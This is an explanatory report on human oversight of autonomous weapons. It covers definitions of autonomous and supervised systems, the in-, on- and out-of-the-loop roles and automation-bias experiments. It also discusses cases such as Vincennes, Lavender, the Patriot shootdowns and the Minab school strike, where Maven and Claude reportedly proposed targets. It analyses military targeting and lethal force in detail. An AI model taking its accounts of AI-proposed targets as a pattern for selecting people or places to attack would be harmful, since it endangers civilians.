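# Human oversight roles in autonomous weapons: approving attacks, supervising them, and whether either is acceptable

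## What autonomous weapons do and where people come in

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once someone has activated it. The Israeli Harpy, a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead, could already detect and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, treats it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. More recently, in February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that reportedly uses onboard AI to find and strike targets even where jamming has cut its radio link.

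This report uses "autonomous" in the engineering sense, to describe a machine that carries out a task while nobody is directing it. Philosophers and lawyers use the same word for a free agent who makes real choices, and Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warn against confusing the two senses. A weapon can be fully autonomous in the engineering sense without having any judgement.

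Most of the debate about these weapons concerns the people who use them, especially the commander, who decides to use the weapon and sets its limits, and the operator, who handles it during the attack. In some arrangements, the operator must approve every attack. In others, the operator supervises and can call an attack off, or nobody has any role after the weapon is launched.

### One attack, step by step

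Suppose an army wants to destroy an air-defence radar that threatens its helicopters. The radar is on a truck somewhere behind the front. The attack runs roughly as follows.

1. **Find.** A surveillance aircraft picks up a radar signal from a valley.
2. **Identify.** Software compares the signal with a library of known emitters and labels it as an air-defence radar. An analyst may check the label against a photograph.
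3. **Track.** Sensors follow the truck, which may drive off at any time.
4. **Select.** Out of everything the sensors have found, a person or a machine picks this radar as the thing to attack.
5. **Approve.** Someone with the authority to do so permits the attack, or refuses.
6. **Fire.** The weapon flies to the radar and explodes.
7. **Assess.** A drone films the site, so that the army can see whether the radar is out of action and whom else the blast hurt.

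Air forces use a six-step version of this list (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), in which "target" covers both selection and approval. The distinction matters for human oversight because a machine may select targets while a person still approves them.

Steps 4 and 6, selecting a target and attacking it, are the *critical functions*, a term the International Committee of the Red Cross has used in this debate since 2014. The usual definitions of an autonomous weapon are based on these two steps. Many weapons automate the other steps without much controversy. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, the drones could correct their own flight paths after losing the radio signal and could detonate by themselves, but according to Just Security, operators still chose the final targets on their screens.

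The earlier steps can also cause harm. Lundgren and Wood compare having a person identify a target, using their own knowledge of the situation, and a machine then track it with having a machine find the target and a person track it. They consider the first arrangement much less fraught. The radar case shows why. If the software in step 2 has mistaken a civilian weather radar for a military one, the officer in step 5 is relying on that wrong label when approving the attack.

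An autonomous weapon can also change the order of the steps. A weapon like the Harpy takes off before anyone has found a particular radar. The commander chooses an area, a period and a kind of target, and the weapon finds, identifies, selects and fires on targets on its own. A person has still decided to attack, but earlier and in more general terms, because the decision covers whatever radars of that type turn out to be in the area.

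### Drawing the line around autonomous weapons

The best-known definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs how the US military develops and uses such weapons. The directive counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further intervention by an operator.

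The Pentagon also defines two related categories. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank candidates, time the shot and steer itself to the target, so long as the operator chooses the target. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Supervised weapons are therefore a kind of autonomous weapon, which newspapers often overlook. The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), called them "human-supervised". The 2023 revision changed this to "operator-supervised" and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, also dropped "human" before "operator" in the main definition, although its new glossary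 still defines an operator as a person.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on what counts as a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a tank formation its scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is hard to say whether the operator or the drones selected those tanks. The drones may have gone from semi-autonomous to autonomous during the flight without anyone changing their settings.

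Lundgren and Wood describe a case in which an armed force trains a chatbot for propaganda and releases it on social media, where it picks out foreign civilians and writes each of them a tailored message. Because the chatbot selects and engages targets without further human input, the American definition, read literally, could put it in the same class as a drone with missiles.

The definition covers only weapon systems, so whether it includes a chatbot depends on what counts as a "weapon". That is open to dispute, because militaries count information operations as part of warfare. The Pentagon avoids this problem with a list of exclusions that includes cyberspace capabilities and mines. The exclusion of mines is more revealing, because a landmine "selects" whoever steps on it and needs no operator. The directive's scope therefore depends on the list as much as on the definition.

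Other definitions are too narrow. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the wording had a political aim. They propose a broad base definition, under which an autonomous weapon is a machine-based weapon that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". A lawyer or an engineer can then add the details their purpose requires, such as which functions are autonomous, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the designers meant the weapon to kill.

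Governments at the United Nations talks in Geneva have agreed on their own definition. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The definition resembles the American one but covers only systems that can attack in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood find this too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town, so a purely defensive interceptor would qualify. Turkey joined the consensus but stated, according to a United Nations transcript, that it regards the wording as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

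Under the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a weapon still counts as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets, because describing a kind of target to a machine is different from selecting a target.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* when the weapon can attack only with that person's approval. A person is *on the loop* when the weapon attacks by itself but that person supervises it and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* when nobody can approve or stop the attack after the weapon is activated.

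The difference between approving attacks and supervising them is clearest when the person does nothing, perhaps because the radio has failed or six alarms are sounding at once. The weapon's *default* is what it does in that case.

| Role | The person's part | Default | Nearest US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | Holds fire | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | Attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous |
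| Out of the loop | None after activation | Attacks | Autonomous, without supervision |

These roles match the American categories only roughly. A pilot who locks a homing missile onto one enemy aircraft and fires has approved that attack and is in the loop, even though nobody can call the missile back. The hardware also doesn't always show which role a person has. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop, supervising it. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. The people who set the procedures chose between the two roles.

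American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a much more flexible standard. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Pentagon's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was still correcting the mistake after the policy's 2023 revision.

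The idea of the loop comes from control engineering. An autopilot works in a loop: it measures an aircraft's heading, compares it with the intended heading, moves the rudder and measures again. A pilot who steers by hand is part of that loop. By the 1970s engineers used the term "supervisory control" for a computer running the loop while a person sets the goals, watches, and occasionally steps in. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels of automation. At the fifth level the computer acts if the person approves, which is nearly what the military calls having a human "in the loop". At the sixth the computer gives the person a limited time to object and then acts, which is nearly what the military calls having a human "on the loop".

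The US Air Force was using both phrases by 2009, in a plan for its future drones that expected people to move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The three-way division reached a wide public in November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* counted as fully autonomous every out-of-the-loop weapon, and also any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision was so limited that the person might as well have been absent.

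The phrase "meaningful human control" soon came to express that doubt. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after a treaty provision on the legal review of new weapons, coined it in a 2013 report on British policy, according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). By May 2014 it was a major theme of the first Geneva talks. It means that people should have enough real influence over a use of force to answer for it. Nobody has settled how much influence is enough, but the vagueness was useful. The political scientist Heather Roff later called the phrase a political concept, meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

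### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight, and it applies to every attack, whatever the weapon. Three of its rules come up often in the debate on autonomous weapons, and the radar on its truck can illustrate all three.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. They may lawfully target an air-defence radar, but not the radar at a civilian airport as long as it serves only civilian traffic.

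*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the harm to civilians the attacker should expect is excessive in relation to the military advantage. If the truck is parked beside a full apartment block and guards a sector where nobody plans to fly, attacking it is probably unlawful.

*Precaution* requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to spare civilians. The attacker must check the target, choose a weapon and a time that will do less harm, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the facts change. Here that might mean waiting an hour for the truck to leave town.

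Some of the rules are harder for a machine to follow than others. A Harpy-like weapon may manage distinction fairly well, because it can identify a radar by its signal. But the signal doesn't show who is in the building next door or how much the commander needs that radar destroyed. Unless a person has settled those questions in advance, or is still there to settle them, the weapon can hit the right object in an attack that should never have taken place.

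### Working well, being lawful, being right

Such an attack raises three different questions, and people who argue about autonomous weapons often answer one as if it were another.

Testing is meant to show how well the weapon performs, including how often it finds the radar, how often it strikes something else, and what happens under jamming. The Pentagon's measure of failure is the "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. This measure depends mainly on what the users intended, so a weapon that destroys a hospital because its operator aimed it there has not malfunctioned.

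Whether using an autonomous weapon is lawful depends on the circumstances as well as the weapon's performance. The same weapon, with the same error rate, may be lawful over open desert and unlawful over a city. Humanitarian law prohibits a weapon everywhere if it behaves so unpredictably that nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. For other weapons, good test results don't settle whether a particular use is lawful.

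Whether the use is morally permissible is a separate question. Horowitz and Scharre report the view that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, and that people ought to make it even if a machine could do so in full compliance with the law. One may reject that view, but a lower error rate does not refute it, because it is not a claim about errors. An operator's approval also does not show that an attack was lawful, since people have approved many unlawful ones.

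"Meaningful human control" bears on both of the last two questions, which is one reason the phrase has been hard to define. Horowitz and Scharre found two schools among its users. One treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons that helps people comply with existing law. The other treats it as a separate requirement, alongside distinction and proportionality. The schools disagree about a weapon that nobody has yet built, which would choose its own targets and comply with every existing rule. The first school would have no further legal objection to it, while the second thinks its use should be illegal if no person had enough control over whom it killed.

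## In the loop: a person approves each attack

A person is in the loop only if they approve a specific attack, so launching a Harpy-like weapon to hunt for radars does not count. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) describes operators giving approval either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. Lists make the role harder to define, because an officer who presses one button to accept thirty proposed targets has formally approved thirty attacks but may have looked at only three of the targets.

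Remote piloting differs from approving attacks that a machine proposes, because the term only describes where the pilot sits. The crew of an American Reaper drone may be thousands of kilometres from the aircraft, but they search the ground through its cameras, choose a target and fire. No missile is fired without them, so they are in the loop. If the drone's software began to propose targets, their job would change to approving or rejecting its proposals.

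Software that only recommends people or places as targets is not a weapon, because humans must still plan the strike, assign an aircraft or missile, and fire. But whoever reads the recommendation must decide whether the machine is right, which is nearly the same task as approving a weapon's proposed attack. Much of the evidence on approval therefore comes from recommendation software. However, several people may handle a recommendation before anyone fires, whereas a weapon's operator may be the only person checking.

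### What a real approval needs

The officer who must approve the strike on the radar truck needs *independent information* to judge the attack, meaning evidence about the truck that doesn't come from the same source as the software's label. A recent photograph would count, but a screen showing "radar, 94% confidence" would not, nor would a second database that had copied its label from the first.

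The officer also needs *time* to look at the photograph, and the *competence* to tell a military radar from a weather radar and to know where the software tends to go wrong. Finally, the officer needs *real freedom to refuse*, which takes more than formal authority. If officers have to justify every refusal to a superior but never an approval, they will learn to approve.

Bode warns that without these conditions, the person in the loop may be "ornamental", giving the appearance of control without affecting the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a similar warning from witnesses before the US Congress in September 2026, who said human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions.

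The opposing thought is that a person approved the attack, so a person judged it. Written out in full, the argument needs more than that:

1. The weapon could not have attacked without a person's approval.
2. That person was able to judge the attack, having independent information, time, competence and the freedom to refuse.
3. People who are able to judge an attack do so, rather than go along with the machine.
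4. Therefore a person judged this attack.

The phrase "a person approves each attack" covers only approval, which is the easiest part to prove because the system can log it. But an officer who checks each target carefully and one who never looks would produce the same log unless the software made a mistake. An armed force could find out which kind of officer it has by mixing false targets into an exercise and counting how many the officer refuses.

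### Vincennes: people decided, and were wrong

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles, but people made the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and fighters used. His crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the US Navy, found that Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

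The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator reported a military code, probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground, and crew members told the captain that the plane was descending. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had seen the same aircraft climbing and decided it was not a threat.

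*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the case as an example of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to trust one's own judgement over a machine's output even when the machine is more reliable. It says that Aegis correctly identified the plane as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. Fogarty's findings support a narrower claim. The system had the correct altitude and code, but no screen labelled the plane an airliner, and the crew had to compare successive altitude readings to see that it was climbing.

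Rogers had the authority to hold fire and a ship full of sensors, but he had too little time and no accurate account of what the sensors had recorded, so it is doubtful that he was in a position to judge well. Still, he made a judgement himself rather than simply deferring to a machine. The Vincennes case is therefore a problem for anyone who values human approval mainly as a safeguard against error.

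### Lavender: twenty seconds, or a full review?

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. By their account, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time, and then approved its wide use.

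The army denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it is lawful. Relying on a December 2024 Washington Post report, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. They say this in a footnote and give no review times of their own.

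The public evidence does not establish how long officers took. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers were in no position to judge whether a person had been marked correctly. A 10% error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, although nobody has shown that the rate in the sample held for the whole list, or that the army attacked everyone on it. Checking a target's sex would catch only the women who were wrongly marked. It would miss a male civilian who had acquired a militant's old phone, a mistake Abraham's sources described.

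According to Kahn and colleagues, the main human decision came earlier, when commanders chose how much doubt about a target to tolerate. That would be a real judgement about policy, but it would not show that anyone had judged the case against a particular man.

### The Minab school and AI in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

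There is little doubt that the United States struck the school. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and concluded that at least one American missile had hit the school, and the UN mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October.

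The reason for the mistake is also fairly clear, although the evidence comes from press reports rather than a published inquiry. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times, citing Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, reported that the school had been inside the compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. American records still listed the site as military. An intelligence analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years.

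AI's part is harder to establish, though the US military certainly used AI to choose targets in this war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the military relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, where staff can plan a strike in minutes. It also draws on Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) writes that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

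The allegation that Maven contributed to this strike comes from people involved in the internal review, who spoke to Bloomberg. According to EconoTimes's summary of what they said, Maven included the mislabelled site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said he believes a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, and nobody has published a record of who approved the strike or how long the review took.

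In an earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blame the analysts who build target lists over many years. They say the compound was probably on one of these lists, which military lawyers also examine, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed an anomaly, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it's unclear whether anyone did. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search turned up the school. That may be true of a system told to search the internet. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting has reduced harm or made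 targeting more accurate.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People left a wrong label in the database, and if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven turned that label into a recommendation that other people trusted. The reviewers lacked independent information. They may have had the time, training and authority to refuse, but if they checked Maven's proposal against the record that had produced it, their agreement was no further evidence that the target was correct. Bloomberg also reported that the military's specialists in civilian harm, who might have consulted other sources, did not assess the site before the strike.

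### Automation bias in decisions to use force

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into two types. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a false target. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, for example by assuming that a building without a warning can't be a school. The bias also affects people who supervise automatic weapons, as in the Patriot missile accidents of 2003.

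Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. After each answer, a "team member" usually gave a second opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in training, and whether its opinion was right.

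People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. The human analyst swayed them more often than the AI when the advisers were well tested, but less often when they were untested. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI would switch after AI advice about 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare the higher rate in the middle group to the overconfidence of beginners, who know enough to trust a technology but not enough to see its limits.

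These are rates of switching, however, and switching to a correct answer isn't a bias. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 correct out of five rounds when guessing would have given 2.5. People that close to guessing have good reason to take advice, so the experiment is better evidence about approval by unskilled people than by trained operators.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) put people in a situation closer to the approver's. Participants played the operator of an armed drone and saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve trials, they saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they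 were. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory, and the second had 423 online.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
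| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In the online experiment, people changed 65.1% of the identifications the machine disputed even when it responded only in a text box, compared with 67.9% when it was a talking humanoid. Participants were slightly less likely to change their answer when they had first identified someone as a civilian, so the robot had slightly less influence when it favoured killing.

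These people were arguably sensible to defer to the robot, since deferring makes sense when you are unsure and think your adviser is better. Their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 55 out of 100, and in the online experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They also had no feedback from which to learn that its advice was random. But an operator who defers to a machine, however sensibly, still lets it decide what the target is, so this defence doesn't support the argument that approving an attack means exercising judgement.

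Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that the work needs repeating with trained personnel. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, suggests that people can be warier when the advice is about ethics. Its participants faced military dilemmas with advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral understanding, and none mentioned following it blindly. This is a weaker test because it relies on what people wrote about their own reasoning, and someone the robot had swayed might not know it. People who doubt a machine's moral judgment can also still trust it to identify objects, which is mostly what an operator relies on it for when deciding whether a truck carries a radar.

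### Can training, design and time restore judgement?

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures come from poor preparation, bad screens and haste, all of which armed forces can fix.

Kahn and colleagues provide the best evidence on training. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all of these rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for sex, age, skill and background in AI, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets also considered the adviser's quality, switching nearly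 twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably doesn't show widespread distrust of machines. Kahn and colleagues counted 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about the number expected if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets, five rounds each, 44% of them with an AI adviser). If so, the 45% would include cadets who were already right, got the same answer from the AI, and had nothing to change.

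The difference in following wrong advice looks more solid, but the cadets and civilians weren't randomly assigned to their groups. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. More of the cadets studied science or engineering, and they took the test three years later, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training made the difference. If it did, a lot of training may be needed to get the same effect. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with none, so a short familiarisation course could make overreliance worse.

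Better interface design could plausibly help, but there is less direct evidence for it. After Vincennes, the Pentagon's review recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, which would have contradicted the crew's most damaging mistake. Holbrook and colleagues propose making operators deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing advice only on request. Such measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but these studies did not test them on decisions to kill. Merely asking for the person's own answer first is not enough. The drone experiments did that, and most participants still deferred to the robot when it disagreed.

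More fundamentally, good software makes checking harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 500 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to target a school. The experiments lasted only ten or twelve rounds, so they can't show whether training or a better screen would keep that officer alert.

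The simplest proposal is to review targets more slowly, and armed forces have more room to do this than they may admit. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would take 500 hours, which about 42 people could cover in twelve-hour shifts. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to match an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. An army that saves nearly 2,000 people could keep 42 of them as reviewers. Slower review works for buildings, which don't move, but much less well for an incoming aircraft.

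Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. Bloomberg's report on Minab gives that some support, since it linked the absence of the civilian-harm specialists to staff cuts. Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This AI could give reviewers the independent information they lacked at Minab if it searches new satellite images and public websites, but if it only reads the old target database, it will confirm the old label.

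## On the loop: a person supervises and can stop the attack

When a person is on the loop, the weapon attacks without needing approval, but the person supervises it and can cancel the attack. Some of the most detailed evidence on how this works in combat comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and other US Army air defences for more than 35 years.

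A supervisor has a veto only while they can still stop the attack. Patriot's operators can abort a missile in flight, so they keep their veto after launch. A Harpy can search for radars for more than two and a half hours, but Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns that its operators may be unable to recall it. If they can't recall it, they are out of the loop, even if they watch the area closely from another aircraft.

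### What a useful veto needs

Suppose a warship's automatic gun starts tracking a friendly helicopter. The supervisor must first *notice* that the gun has picked a target that needs a second look. The supervisor must then *understand* that the target is a helicopter, which takes evidence other than the gun's own label, just as it does for an officer approving an attack. Next, the supervisor must *decide* to stop the gun, knowing that if the target is a missile after all, it may hit the ship. Finally, the *abort* has to reach the gun and take effect before the gun fires. The veto is useful only if:

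time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the abort to work < time left before the harm

Even with a fast stop button, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and understand what is happening. Scharre cites Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed sensors froze and the autopilot switched off. The pilots recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. But they kept misunderstanding what the aircraft was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people aboard died.

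Scharre calls some vetoes "the illusion of control". His example is an inattentive driver who could in theory grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic. But he also thinks a late veto can help. A supervisor who fails to save one helicopter may still save another by switching the gun off. The benefit depends on how fast the weapon attacks and how much ammunition it carries. A supervisor can do more about a drone that fires one missile every ten minutes than about one that fires all its missiles at once.

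### Why armed forces let air defences fire by themselves

Navies began to automate their last line of defence in the 1970s because low-flying anti-ship missiles left crews too little time to react (Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, can track an incoming missile and fire at it automatically. Aegis (the system aboard the Vincennes) and Patriot (a land-based missile system) can also attack without a person triggering each shot (ARI, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026). *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that had a supervised automatic mode.

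The military case for supervised weapons is that they keep firing unless a person stops them, even when an attack comes too fast for the crew to approve each shot. Waiting for approval in such an attack would let missiles through. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives this as the reason for the automatic modes on Patriot and Aegis. Hawley, despite his criticism, agrees that a mass missile attack calls for a high level of automation. He also warns about supervisors who trust the machine too little and hold it back when it should act. The philosopher Seumas Miller has also defended some supervised weapons on moral grounds.

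Patriot's engineers, however, adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistakes in identification are much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for crews to manage each interception themselves. The Army came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on automation in air defence, but he couldn't persuade the people developing the system and its training.

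### An illustrative time budget

The numbers in this example are invented. A radar detects a missile 30 km away that is closing at 700 metres per second. It will arrive in about 43 seconds (30,000 ÷ 700). The supervisor needs 22 seconds for one full review, from noticing the engagement to making an abort take effect.

With a single missile, the supervisor finishes the review with about 21 seconds to spare. If six arrive together, the supervisor can finish only one review, because the second would end after 44 seconds, just too late. The other five engagements go unreviewed. If one of the six tracks is a mistake and nothing indicates which, the supervisor has a one-in-six chance of checking the right one, even if every review is perfect.

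To review all six alone, the supervisor would have about seven seconds for each. Spending the full 22 seconds on each would take 132 seconds, so the radar would have to detect the missiles more than 92 km away. The supervisor could instead switch the whole system off, but that would also stop it from defending against the five real missiles.

In practice, the supervisor would have less time than in the example, which counts all the time until impact. An interceptor has to launch early enough to reach its target, and at some point an abort comes too late. If the last chance to abort comes more than 21 seconds before the missile would arrive, the supervisor can't finish even one review. Bode and Watts found that several real close-in weapons, including the Dutch-built Goalkeeper gun and Russia's Pantsir-S1, reportedly take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. A supervisor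 of such a weapon can decide when to switch on the automatic mode, but can hardly examine each target.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, the computer of an American Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and launched in self-defence, killing both airmen in the jet.

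*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, reports that Patriot's classification criteria were very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder, the device that answers the query, had a fault its crew didn't know about. A second type of query might have identified the jet, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its operators relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. They lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

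The board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes, but that runs from the classification to the aircraft's destruction and so covers more than the decision. The board's figure deserves the most weight because its members had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

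This crew may not have been on the loop. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on the automatic mode for both shootdowns of 2003, but the British board described a crew that decided to engage and launched the missile. If the battery was in its semi-automatic mode, it would not have fired without the crew, so their mistake was to approve the attack, trusting the same wrong label.

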